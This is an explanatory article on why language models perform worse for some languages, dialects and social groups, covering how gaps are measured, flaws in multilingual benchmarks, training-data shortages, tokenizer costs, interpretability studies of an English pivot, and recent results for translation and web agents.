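# Unequal performance of language models across languages, dialects and social groups

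## What unequal performance means and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large collections of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They work less well for some groups of users than for others, which researchers call a quality-of-service harm. Much of the difference is linked to the language, dialect or accent a person uses.

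Unequal performance can show up in a single question. Kreeda Bharti is an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992, and the Wikipedia article about it exists only in Hindi. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation was founded. The model gave the right year when asked in Hindi but often gave a wrong one when asked in Hebrew. It had therefore learned the fact, but a Hebrew speaker was less likely to get the correct answer.

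### The claim and the harm

Unequal performance entered the standard lists of AI risks through *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues that described 21 risks. The paper classed this risk as already observed, while some of the others were only anticipated. It illustrates the problem with a fictitious chatbot that cannot say in Czech whether dolphins are fish but then explains it fluently in English. It also cites real results, including lower scores outside English for the GPT and T5 models of the time.

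Weidinger and colleagues distinguished language used by a group from text about that group. A model may handle Swahili sentences badly, whatever they are about. It may also handle Kurdish history worse than American history, which leaves a Kurdish user worse off even if they write perfect English. The researchers traced both problems to training data that contains too little text by and about the group.

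The claim also covers differences within one language. People write differently depending on their class, schooling and age, and on whether they grew up with the language. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that anti-discrimination law typically leaves out class and education, so people whom a model fails on those grounds may have no legal remedy. They also warned that developers can miss these failures, because users who learn that a system handles their dialect badly switch to a dialect it handles well.

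Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks on harms from algorithms in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and found that poor service affects people in three ways. The first is alienation, the feeling that the makers of a product did not have you in mind. The second is extra labour. One user of voice technology said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." The third is lost benefit. One speaker's message came out with the opposite meaning, which wasted a lot of somebody else's time. Most of their examples come from speech recognition, but the same effects easily apply to language models. A Hebrew speaker who retypes a question in English does extra labour, and one who trusts a wrong year in the answer loses the benefit.

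Stereotyping is a different harm, in which a system's output spreads beliefs about a group. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) notes that it can hurt people who never use the system. Unfair allocation is another harm, in which a system withholds a job, a loan or a flat. These harms can lead to one another. Shelby and colleagues give the example of job application videos, where applicants may miss out on a job because software understands them poorly. In the other direction, a filter that treats a dialect as offensive may lead its speakers to rewrite their posts, which is extra labour.

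The boundaries between these categories have changed. In 2020 a leading survey classified performance differences, along with demeaning language, as representational harm. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list quality-of-service, representational and allocational harms separately, which is now the usual division.

### Languages, dialects and tokens

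A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data to train on, however many people speak it. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, but Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2021 that nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for it. Most languages are low-resource. Fewer than 5% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a meaningful presence online, according to a Stanford white paper summarised in Tech Brew's *Studies explore challenges of AI for low-resource languages*.

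Grieve and colleagues define a dialect as a variety of language that reflects the social background of the people who produce it, such as their region, class or ethnicity. The dialect researchers have tested most is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that mainly African Americans speak. In AAE, "She be working late" means that she regularly works late, not that she is working late now. Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach, has no such verb form and needs an adverb, as in "She usually works late."

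Before a model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the pieces that the model reads and that its provider bills for. The same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another, which affects the price and some test scores.

### Computing a gap

To compare two languages fairly, a tester needs parallel text: the same content in both, so that a difference in results comes from the form. (For dialects the second version is often synthetic, meaning that rules or a model produced it and no speaker wrote it.)

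Take an invented test of 100 questions in English and Swahili. A model gets 80 right in English and 74 in Swahili. Question by question, it loses 10 that it had right in English and gains 4 that it had wrong. Two figures follow:

- The net gap is 80 − 74 = 6 percentage points.
- The conditional loss, the share of questions answered correctly in English that go wrong in Swahili, is 10 / 80 = 12.5%.

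The second figure makes the loss look twice as large, but it is misleading on its own. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose that in English the model always gets 70 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its expected score is 80. If the same English test is run again, about five of the ten uncertain questions it first got right will go wrong, and about five of the ten it first got wrong will come right. The score is still 80 and the net gap between the two English runs is zero, but the conditional loss is 5 / 80, or 6.25%, so half of the apparent loss in Swahili would have appeared from rerunning the test in English.

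Let pᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly in English and qᵢ the chance in Swahili. The net gap estimates the average of pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero if pᵢ = qᵢ for every question. The conditional loss, the share of questions answered correctly in English that the model gets wrong in Swahili, estimates Σpᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / Σpᵢ. If pᵢ = qᵢ for every question, this becomes Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σpᵢ, which is still above zero if the model gets any question right only some of the time. This bias arises because questions are selected by their first English result, which keeps lucky correct answers and excludes unlucky wrong ones. Rerunning the English test and computing the same loss for the rerun gives a baseline to compare with the Swahili loss.

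The net gap can also be too small to distinguish from chance. If a model performed equally well in both languages, 14 changed answers would still split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. Real tests can be this small. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares models on 98 items in English, Korean and Hindi, and reports that the leading models in each language differ by a single item.

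*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) repeated a physics test in English, with two OpenAI models each answering 19 questions that need no picture five times. All 190 answers were correct. When the questions were translated into 53 languages, 17 of 1,007 answers (1.7%) counted as wrong. The paper rightly lists chance among the possible causes, because 190 correct answers, if independent, are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

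Randomness accounts for much of the real gap between languages on factual questions. Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers to each question in each language and pooled them. The pooled answers agreed across languages for roughly 90% of the questions in one test and 95% in another, so the wrong answers were mostly scattered around the answer the model gave in the original language. Most people ask a question only once, however, so a model whose answers vary more in Hebrew still serves Hebrew speakers worse.

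The result may also not extend to longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with tools such as email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, even though a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. For most agents, extra attempts did not recover the loss because the same tasks failed every time.

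### Faults in the tests

Mistranslated test questions can make a model look worse than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of school maths problems that has been a standard multilingual test since 2022. After the authors corrected the faulty problems and tightened the grading, the gap between languages effectively disappeared for the strongest models. They caution that these models now do so well on MGSM in every language that a gap would be hard to see, and that harder tests might still find one.

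Meta's *OmnilingualGAIA2* attributes 55% of its measured performance gap to the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to errors by the automatic grader. Close to half of the raw gap was therefore an artefact. Translation defects affected only 6.4% of all task–language pairs, but they account for a large share of the gap because the gap is itself a small part of all tasks.

Mistranslations made by the model itself belong in the score. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that worked in English on a problem in another language and mistranslated "two letters to each of them" as two letters in total. The test was sound, and a real user would have met the same error.

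Test settings also affect scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) limited answers to 512 tokens, and 78.8% of Telugu answers and 36.8% of Bengali answers reached that limit. Languages that need more tokens per sentence reach the limit sooner, so a low Telugu score may be partly due to the limit rather than the model's ability in Telugu.

### Whose questions, and whose harm

Even a perfect translation keeps the original's subject matter. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is probably the most translated English test. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, and the annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. North America or Europe was the subject of 84.9% of the questions that needed geographic knowledge, and 73.9% of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the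 United States. A Swahili translation of a question on US law therefore tests how well a model handles Swahili but not how well it handles Kenyan law, which is the "about" half of Weidinger and colleagues' distinction.

Singh and colleagues proposed better translations and separate scores for culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions. Their human reviewers edited 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked. Compared with their ranking on the mixed test, models changed rank an average of 5.7 times per language on the sensitive questions and 3.4 times on the neutral ones. The split doesn't cleanly isolate culture, because the sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, while the neutral ones lean towards science and medicine.

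Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, called for tests built from local material. They reviewed 2,024 studies from 2021 to 2024 and found that English was the most frequent language even though they had excluded English-only tests. Their main evidence for localising is that model rankings on a test of real Chinese exam questions correlated at 0.68 with users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated MMLU. This is limited support, because it covers only one high-resource language and because ARC, a machine-translated science test, reached 0.82 in Chinese in the same table. The material that local questions cover is a better argument for them than these correlations.

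Localising also has a drawback, because a test written from scratch in Swahili has no English version against which to compute a gap. ECLeKTic, the 2025 test that supplied the Kreeda Bharti question, avoids this problem by starting from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and translating from there into others. Among agent tests, Caciolai and colleagues mention one from 2026 that adapts its tasks to each locale and another that was written natively. Caciolai's team used machine translation because it keeps the automatic grader usable. Developers have not caught up with these methods. As of August 2026, the Meta team wrote, multilingual testing of leading agents rarely went beyond single-question knowledge tests such as Global MMLU, and the document OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 Thinking reported no multilingual results.

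An older criticism comes from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never said what was harmful, to whom, or why. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a motive, but only four had a technique that addressed it. Several papers on AAE, for example, had shown that grammar-analysis software failed on it, but they treated AAE as one more difficult kind of text and ignored its speakers, whom schools, landlords and courts already penalise for how they talk. Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to draw on scholarship about language and social hierarchy, state the harm and whom it affects, and start from the experience of those people.

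In recent work, Grieve and colleagues brought sociolinguistics to language models, and Ziems and colleagues argue for involving affected people at every stage of development, but the benchmarks have changed less. The Meta team had three native-speaking linguists inspect the agents' work, which is a good check on quality, but linguists are not the users. None of these benchmarks records whether a Telugu speaker rephrased the question, switched to English or gave up.

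## Why models handle some languages worse: data, capacity, tokens and English

A language model does worse in Odia or Hausa than in English for several reasons. Developers have less text in those languages to train it on. Many languages share one network of limited size. The tokenizer splits text in some scripts into far more pieces than English text. The model may also do part of its processing in something close to English, though the evidence that this causes mistakes is much weaker than for the other causes.

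### Data

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Joshi, Santy and colleagues compared Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which had about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. Two large catalogues of language datasets held 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali. They then sorted 2,485 languages into six classes, using Wikipedia to measure raw text and the catalogues to measure labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task).

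| Class | Name | Languages | Example | What it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Warlpiri | Almost no text or labelled data |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | Fijian | Some text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | Zulu | A few labelled datasets |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | Indonesian | Much text, too little labelled data |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | Korean | Much text, a fair amount of labelled data |
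| 5 | The Winners | 7 | English | Plenty of both |

These classes weight labelled data heavily, which made sense when every task needed its own dataset. Today's models learn mostly from raw text, and labelled examples matter mainly in later stages such as safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. So the amount of text on the web is now a better guide.

Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web. In one of its 2026 crawls, English had 41% of pages, German 6%, Arabic 0.65% and Fijian 0.0001% (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026, *M-GATE*). The number of speakers explains little of this. Tamil has about 85 million speakers and Icelandic 370,000, yet their shares are 0.049% and 0.038%. The software that detects a page's language probably undercounts some non-Latin scripts, but the correction would have to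 be enormous to close this gap. Burkert and colleagues also found that a language's share correlates closely with how well models translate it.

Other estimates of English's share of the web differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites are in English, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts English at only 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. The Common Crawl figure is the most useful of the three for explaining how models behave, because it describes text that developers train on.

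Filtering can make the shortage worse. Developers sort pages with automatic language detectors, which make more mistakes with rare languages and non-standard English. A filter meant to keep English pages can therefore throw out text in AAE. Common Crawl has asked volunteers for the addresses of pages in languages other than English. Vaughan, one of its engineers, counted over 4,700 addresses from 67 people, a tiny number compared with billions of pages.

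Several projects have tried to create the missing data. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB, 2022) produced a translation model for 200 languages. Its researchers interviewed speakers of low-resource languages, paid professional translators for test sentences and a small set of training sentences, and searched the web for matching sentence pairs. They reported a 44% improvement over the previous best systems on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The test sentences, called FLORES-200, are now the standard material for comparing performance across languages.

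BLOOM (2022) was a general language model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. It covered 46 human languages, and English made up only about 30% of its training text. BigScience, a volunteer collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built it using a French public supercomputer. The group reported competitive results, which improved after further training on many tasks at once.

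Aya came from Cohere's research lab, which recruited about 3,000 people in 119 countries to write and correct instructions and answers in 65 languages. The first Aya model (2024) covered 101 languages and beat an improved version of BLOOM on most tasks. *Tiny Aya* (2026) covers 70 languages with 3.35 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a laptop. Cohere reported leading translation quality for its size.

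Masakhane is a network of African researchers and speakers who build tools for their own languages. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), its members, many without formal training in the field, produced translation benchmarks for over 30 African languages. In a later project, *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), Adelani and colleagues translated news in 16 languages and found that a few thousand good sentences were enough to adapt an existing model usefully. This is probably the most encouraging result for a small language community, because a few people can produce that much text, although someone else must first have trained a large multilingual model.

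Machine translation can supply far more text at low cost, but Pava, Meinhardt and colleagues warn in Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) that the translations may lack linguistic precision and cultural understanding. A model trained on text translated into Swahili, for example, could learn Swahili words for American subject matter.

### Capacity

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau et al., 2019) used the term "curse of multilinguality" for a problem with models of fixed size. Beyond some point, adding languages to such a model lowers its performance in each. Cohere reduced the number of languages from 101 in one model to 23 in the next, Aya 23, so that each language would get more of the model's capacity.

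"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" compared models of the same size trained on between 7 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance, especially for low-resource languages, because a model can reuse what it learns from one language in another. Beyond 15, performance fell because more languages shared the same parameters. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Using a larger model reduced this loss.

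How much larger it has to be is a question that Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, addressed with 774 training runs, on models of up to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and fitted this formula for each language:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the effective amount of training text, E is the loss that no model could remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. D includes text in the language plus text in other languages, weighted by how much each of them helps.

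Increasing model size alone cannot make up for a shortage of text in a language. As N grows, the middle term of the formula shrinks towards zero, but B / D^β does not change. Training repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a limit. If a language has U tokens of text, repeating them is worth at most as much as having U(1 + 1/λ) tokens of distinct text, where λ sets how fast the benefit fades. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the limit would be three times the original text. Longpre and colleagues saw these diminishing returns in Hindi and Swahili, for which their training runs reused the same text many times.

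By one estimate, doubling the number of languages without losing quality takes a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then has 1.66 / 2 = 83% as much text as before, and what the model learns from the other languages makes up the difference. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it nearly doubles, rising by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96.

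That is expensive, but the model itself grows by only 18%. Limited capacity is therefore probably a minor cause of the gaps in the largest commercial models and a bigger one in small models that run on cheap devices. This is an extrapolation, because the study's largest model is far smaller than the leading systems. Loss is also only a rough guide to answer quality. To address limited capacity in *Tiny Aya*, Cohere trained one shared base model and then tuned separate versions for different regions.

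Languages also differ in how much training on one improves a model's performance in another. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on one language alone. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs that shared a script interfered with each other less than pairs that did not, with average scores of −0.23 and −0.39 on a scale where zero means no effect. Training on other languages therefore helps less with a language that has little text and its own script.

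### Tokens

A script of its own causes trouble even before the model reads anything. Most current tokenizers use a method called byte-level byte pair encoding, which works like this:

1. A computer stores text as bytes. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in the Hindi or Odia script takes three.
2. The tokenizer's vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes.
3. An algorithm finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of training text and adds it to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 260,000 tokens.
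4. If most of that text is English, English sequences win most of the places. Common words such as "the" become single tokens, while few Odia sequences are frequent enough to get in.
5. When a user later writes in Odia, the tokenizer finds few long matches and falls back on single characters or even single bytes.

Unequal training text explains much of the difference in token counts between languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained tokenizers that differed only in how much of their training text was French. With no French, the tokenizer needed about 1.82 times as many tokens for French as for English. With 25% French, it needed 1.17 times as many, and raising the share further made little difference.

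Equal amounts of text would not remove the whole difference, however. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on the same content in many scripts. Even with large vocabularies, the tokenizers still split text in some scripts into more pieces than text in others.

The usual measure is the token premium, the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number for the same text in English. For parallel sentences i in language L,

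P = Σ T(xᵢ in L) / Σ T(xᵢ in English),

where T counts tokens. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, used it to estimate the monthly bill for a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 input and 400 output tokens in English. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. In English, 80 million input tokens cost $20 and 40 million output tokens cost $80. The total of $100 was about INR 9,400 at the November 2026 exchange rate. The same chats cost about INR 17,100 in Marathi, with a premium of 1.82 (1.815 before rounding), and about INR 47,300 in Odia, with a premium of 5.01.

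The premium also reduces how much content fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At Marathi's premium of 1.82, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content as about 70,300 tokens of English (128,000 / 1.82), or 55% of what an English user gets. Replies also take longer, because the model produces them one token at a time.

The rupee figures are estimates and assume that the bot replies in the user's language. Writing the fixed instructions in English would narrow the gap. The choice of model can also affect the cost more than the choice of language. By the same method, Odia on Sarvam 105B, a model from an Indian company, costs about INR 5,100, less than English on GPT-5 mini.

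Premiums have fallen a lot since 2023, when Petrov and colleagues reported figures of up to 15 in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. In the same year Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT's window of 4,096 tokens could not fit even one worked example alongside most Telugu and Amharic items in a summarisation test. Arimbur and colleagues measured older and newer tokenizers on the same sentences:

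| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's tokenization of Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, got slightly worse while that of most other languages improved. The script itself is unlikely to be the cause, since Sarvam reports a token premium of only 1.81 with a vocabulary that has room for Ol Chiki. But in a vocabulary of fixed size, making room for some languages leaves less for others. A tokenizer that Serval optimised for French and English needed 30% to 38% more tokens for Spanish and German than a general tokenizer with a vocabulary of the same size.

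*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median token premium of 1.88 for African languages on GPT-5's tokenizer, ranging from 1.35 for Hausa to 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a West African script. Somide divides each language's tokens per word by the tokens per word in English, which gives the true premium only if a text and its English version have the same number of words. One Zulu word can express what takes several words in English, so if 100 English words became 70 in Zulu, Somide's figure of 2.26 for Zulu would mean a true premium of about 1.58.

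Tokens per word can be compared safely between tokenizers for a single language, because the word count stays the same. For Amharic, the figure falls from 9.68 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 7.36 with GPT-5's and 2.47 with that of Gemma 4, Google's open model. Ethiopian developers working with Amharic text can therefore cut their token count by about two thirds by switching from GPT-5 to Gemma 4.

A lower token count does not by itself make a model better, though. Schmidt and colleagues (2024), cited in Meister's *TokEval* (2026), found that minimising tokens did not reliably improve results. Rust and colleagues (2021) found that replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language helped on nearly all tasks. The two findings are compatible because a dedicated tokenizer may split words in more sensible places as well as into fewer tokens.

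Evidence from African languages is also mixed. Somide found almost no correlation between the token premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 languages (r = 0.04). Wolof had a low premium of 1.52 and an accuracy of 37%, while Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and an accuracy of 59%. Lundin and colleagues (2026), cited by Serval, found that more tokens per word did predict lower accuracy across 16 African languages. A higher token count necessarily raises cost and waiting time and leaves less room for context, but it does not necessarily lower accuracy. The amount of training text better explains Wolof's result.

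### English inside the model

A model trained on plenty of text in other languages, with a fair tokenizer, could still favour English internally. The English pivot is the hypothesis that a model handles other languages through internal representations close to English.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, uses English internally when it processes other languages. A model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, and a final step turns the last list into a probability for every possible next token. The researchers applied that final step to the lists from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. They gave the model tasks with one-word answers, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. The early layers produced nothing readable.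 In the middle layers, the English word "flower" became more likely than the Chinese word, which became the more likely of the two only near the end.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences instead of single words, and used newer models. Words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, tended to pass through English, while grammatical words often did not. The researchers also tried steering, which adds numbers to a model's middle layers to push it towards a topic. Steering worked better with numbers computed from English text, even when the model was reading and writing another language. Steering gives stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it changes the model's behaviour instead of only reading its layers.

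A competing interpretation is that the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language. The logit lens can only show the nearest word in the vocabulary, and in a model trained mostly on English, the nearest word to a general concept of a flower is likely to be "flower". Wendler and colleagues themselves leaned towards this view, though they suggested that the concept space lies closer to English than to other languages. In a follow-up, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's internal representation over several languages and put the average back into the model. Translation improved slightly, which would be surprising if the model needed the concept's English representation.

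*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports both shared concepts across languages and a privileged place for English in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that stand for something recognisable, and traced how they affect one another. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and separate features then selected the output language. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms changed the answers accordingly in each language. The shared features connected more directly to English output words, while French and Chinese relied more on extra features for the language. These results fit shared concepts with English as the default output better than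 a literal translation into English and back.

It is less clear whether any of this causes errors. A model that writes out its reasoning in English can mistranslate the question, as happened with the "two letters to each of them" problem, but that translation is visible in the text. The best evidence on hidden translation comes from *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), in which Bafna and colleagues studied word translation across 108 language pairs. In a large share of the failures, the middle layers already held the right concept, often as a word in another language, but the model failed to produce it in the target language. This happened most with low-resource target languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for factual questions and improved accuracy with a shortcut that skips some of the final layers.

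Both studies find that errors arise when the model turns shared concepts into words in a particular language. Neither shows that the shared space's closeness to English causes these errors. A model trained on little Odia would have trouble producing the Odia word whatever its middle layers looked like, and without the shared concepts it might not have reached the answer at all. To separate the effect of English from that of scarce data, researchers would need to train models on the same amount of Odia but with different dominant languages, and compare their errors.

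## How much worse the answers are across languages, dialects and accents

The largest gaps are between English and low-resource languages. Gaps between English dialects are usually a few percentage points on exam questions but can be larger when a model has to carry out a task.

### Languages

The best measurement across languages comes from M-GATE, a benchmark that the translation company RWS published in August 2026. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on 29 languages with round-trip translation. For example, a model translates an English sentence into Fijian, then translates the Fijian back into English in a separate request. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare the result with the original and score how much of the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1.

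These scores allow a fair comparison because every language gets the same English sentences and the judges only compare English with English, which requires no knowledge of the language being tested. When three professional linguists scored 300 of the same pairs, they agreed with the judges about as well for low-resource languages (r = 0.78) as for high-resource ones (r = 0.80).

Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. These scores equal about 4.5 and 2.2 on the original scale, where 4 means a minor detail is lost and 2 means a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. The test sentences are deliberately hard, so scores would probably be higher on everyday sentences. Models often fail to preserve who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed".

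Scores correlate at r = 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so web share statistically accounts for about three quarters of the variation. The clearest exception is Maltese, which makes up only 0.003% of Common Crawl but scores about 0.74. Maltese is an official EU language, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated text from institutions makes up for the lack of web pages.

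The gap is narrowing. Between the earliest and the newest models in the test, the average for the ten lowest-resource languages rises from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rises from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the low-resource group. The starting point is uncertain because few of the models date from before 2025. The newest came out in June 2026.

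Round trips can flatter a model. A clumsy word-for-word Fijian sentence may turn back into good English, and because the same model makes both trips, its errors can cancel out. A direct test of grammar avoids this problem. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave open models pairs of sentences that differ by one agreement error, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checked which sentence each model rated as more probable. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the largest models were right 97.9% of the time in the seven languages with the most text. In the 36 languages with the least text they were right 65.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. (Some of the 36, such as Gothic, have no living speakers.)

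Post-training lowered these figures to 94.5% and 62.5%. Chen and Jumelet conclude that it harms low-resource languages more. These languages lost slightly fewer percentage points than the languages with the most text, but they lost 18% of their margin over guessing, compared with 7%.

Web agents, which click links and fill in forms for a user, also perform unequally across languages. For *LOWAGENT* (October 2026), Monjur, Nisar and colleagues built six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking site and a government portal. They made versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic with the same code and tasks, and native speakers checked the translations. One agent completed a shopping task in English, but in the Bengali version it found the right product, skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the price limit. The table gives the share of the 450 text tasks that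 agents completed in English, and the change in percentage points for the other languages.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −8.9 | −11.2 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −11.6 | −16.0 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

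A newer model does not necessarily perform more evenly across languages. GPT-6 Luna loses more than GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages, and in Amharic both complete about 69% of the tasks. The small open models, which anyone can run cheaply, do much worse, and Llama completes about 6% of the Amharic tasks. Gemini's loss in Hindi is about seven tasks and could be due to chance.

Monjur and colleagues switched reasoning off for the Gemini and GPT Luna models, so the table does not show those models' best performance. In M-GATE, turning reasoning on improved translation scores in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

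Language models do not always perform best in English. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short scenarios in 12 languages. One read "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the models were asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o answered 94% correctly in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English. English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, but was level with the top-scoring languages for Grok-3. All three models did badly in Japanese, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 51%, no better than guessing.

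Native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the questions were about equally hard for people in each. Catalan's result is the most surprising, because the web has far less text in Catalan than in English. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that similarity to Spanish helps and that tokenizers may suit some languages better. But the test has only 40 scenarios, all built on the same sentence pattern, and it allows only one-word answers. It shows that models can do worse in English than in another language on a particular task, but it doesn't show that Spanish speakers generally get better answers.

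### Local knowledge and values

A model can write a language well and still give wrong answers in it. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Total scores fell from 90.7% in English to 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian. About half of each drop comes from one model, Cohere's Aya Expanse, which often replied to Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz. Without it, scores would drop by about 6 points in Kazakh and 8 in Mongolian.

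The published totals imply that the other seven models averaged at least 98% for fluency in Mongolian but no more than 72% for accuracy, so the wording would give Mongolian speakers little warning of a mistake. The fluency figure is somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and models are less reliable judges of low-resource languages.

Some of Beibitkhan's questions concern Kazakh and Mongolian culture, but the paper doesn't score them separately. BLEnD, which Myung and colleagues published in 2024, tests everyday local knowledge. Its question–answer pairs, about 52,600 in 13 languages, cover subjects such as food, family and holidays in 16 countries and regions. Local people supplied the answers. GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored up to 57 percentage points higher on one culture than on another.

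BLEnD also shows that fluency and local knowledge are separate. For cultures with a low-resource language, models answered better in English than in the local language, so some facts they could give in English were unavailable to people asking in their own language. A model can also be fluent in Korean but lack information about what people eat in North Korea, or fluent in Spanish but lack information about how school works in Mexico as opposed to Spain. MultiLoKo, a 2025 test by Hupkes and Bogoychev with questions written separately for each of 31 languages, also found low average scores and large differences between languages.

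Values are harder to test because questions about them have no correct answer. For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) took questions from two international opinion surveys. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

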